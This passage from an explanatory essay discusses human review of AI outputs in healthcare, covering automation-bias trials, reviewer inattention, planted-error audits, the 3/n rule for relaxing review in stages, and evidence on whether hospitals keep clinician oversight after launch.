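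The physicians sometimes overruled the AI. It was always wrong in the last round, so they had to disagree with it to answer correctly. But Schlicker and colleagues found that the physicians' performance declined as the AI became less reliable, even when they were more accurate than the AI. At that point, hiding its output might protect patients better than asking people to check it. The experiment tested one skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most real systems do. The sounds and images in the last round were also deliberately mismatched, which may have made the task harder.

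The physicians' answers were better evidence of the malfunction than their impressions. At the start, the AI was wrong 10% of the time and the physicians about 19%, so they can't have disagreed with it in more than about 29% of cases. At the end, they disagreed with it in at least 58%. Counting disagreements would have shown the rate at least doubling, although most of the physicians did not report a decline. A team that relies on reviewers to say when something seems wrong can therefore miss a malfunction like this one. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, lists override rates among the things a hospital should monitor after launch.

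A model's errors can still mislead reviewers who have had AI training. NEJM Clinician describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which is now long out of date. One group received correct suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, and those given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial's preprint, reports that it took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Since both groups had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training reduced the effect of the flawed suggestions.

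Reviewers may also become less attentive over time. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones, and that clinicians may grow less vigilant if the AI seldom makes mistakes. Alarm fatigue is the related tendency to take alarms less seriously after many false ones. In the earlier example with 16 unsafe answers among about 515 flagged ones, a reviewer who approved everything would be right 97% of the time. Fang and colleagues mention loss of trust as a consequence of false alarms, but they did not measure how radiologists reacted to them, so their study provides little evidence of how quickly radiologists lose trust.

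A team can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing answers with known errors into the queue, while making sure none of them reaches a customer. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors in January and 30 of 50 similar ones in June, they have probably become less attentive. Planted errors also get reviewers used to seeing mistakes, so real ones surprise them less.

Most of this evidence comes from medical diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues) reviewed 140 studies of people working with medical AI and found fewer on triage, treatment decisions and administration than on diagnosis. We know even less about how well a loan officer or a content moderator would catch a model's errors.

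### What review is good for

Human review can start the day a threshold is crossed, whereas retraining may have to wait months for labels. Review is also easy to reverse, because the model stays the same and the team can stop reviewing at any time. It also produces labels, because reviewers judge whether each output they check was right. If outcomes take a year to arrive, these may be the only labels available soon after a change.

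When reviewers defer to the model, their labels become less reliable. Suppose the pharmacy's model is wrong in 10% of a random sample of answers, and reviewers accept 40% of the wrong ones, so they record an error rate of 6%. If the tolerance is 8%, the pharmacy will conclude that the model is fine and stop the extra review too soon. One remedy is to have reviewers answer some of the questions themselves before they see the model's answer, and to use those first answers as the labels. Cognitive forcing didn't improve the physicians' final decisions, but the model's answer can't influence a label recorded before the reviewer sees it.

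Human review works much better for severe failures than for calibration drift. A pharmacist may recognize a fatal dose on sight, but checking forecasts one at a time won't reveal drift, which shows up only across many of them. A hospital whose forecasts have drifted should recalibrate them and use human review mainly to look for the cause.

Because of the cost and the risk of inattention, heavy review makes most sense as a temporary measure while the team prepares a rollback or a new version. If it goes on for months, the team is paying for both the model and the people whose workload it was supposed to reduce.

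### Relaxing review in stages

The pharmacy should tighten review when it has strong evidence that the error rate is above the tolerance, and relax it only when it has strong evidence that the rate is below. If the results support neither conclusion, the current level of review should stay in place. This also prevents a borderline model from switching back and forth between review levels, as separate entry and exit limits do for bank trading desks.

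One way to relax review is to tie it to the number of patients treated. Suppose a hypothetical AI prescribes acne creams from a short list, without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and then they check only a weekly sample. On Liu and Liu's scale, the AI moves up a level after the 100th patient, when it no longer needs approval for each case.

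Even if physicians found no serious errors at either point, the AI could still be making some. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 3% after 100 prescriptions without one, and 0.6% after 500. An AI that made a serious error in 1% of prescriptions would have a 37% chance of making none in the first 100, but less than a 1% chance of making none in all 500. If physicians deferred to the AI and missed half of its serious errors, the upper limits would double to 6% and 1.2%.

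The last stage adds evidence slowly. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week with an error rate of 0.6%, and physicians check 20 of them. Six patients a week would receive a wrong prescription, but each week's sample would have only an 11% chance of including an error. Finding the first one would take almost nine weeks on average.

That schedule is probably tolerable for acne creams, because most mistakes would be mild and a doctor could correct them, but it would be reckless for blood thinners. For those, a regulator could require several thousand approved prescriptions before first relaxing the approval requirement, and restore it in full after any serious error.

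### Whether hospitals keep reviewing after launch

All of this assumes someone is still responsible for review once the model is in use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 clinical AI studies, none of which described a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue oversight after launch, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and early testing. Yesil does not give the review's title or authors, so it is hard to check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as formal.

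Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" goes further than this finding supports. A study may describe how developers built a model but omit what the hospital did later. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of how clinical staff take part in such projects, found that papers report this involvement inconsistently and often selectively. Twelve is also a small number, so even if these were a random sample of all projects and reported everything, up to 22% of projects could have such a mechanism.

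*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of other reviews, reaches the milder conclusion that oversight after launch exists, but that the literature describes it incompletely and contains little evidence from systems in routine care. Published guidance may be part of the reason. Evans (2026) notes that the many frameworks and reporting guidelines for clinical decision support systems have limitations in how they cover the involvement of health professionals. A hospital could closely follow a guideline that leaves out review after launch and still have nobody assigned to respond when a metric crosses its threshold.
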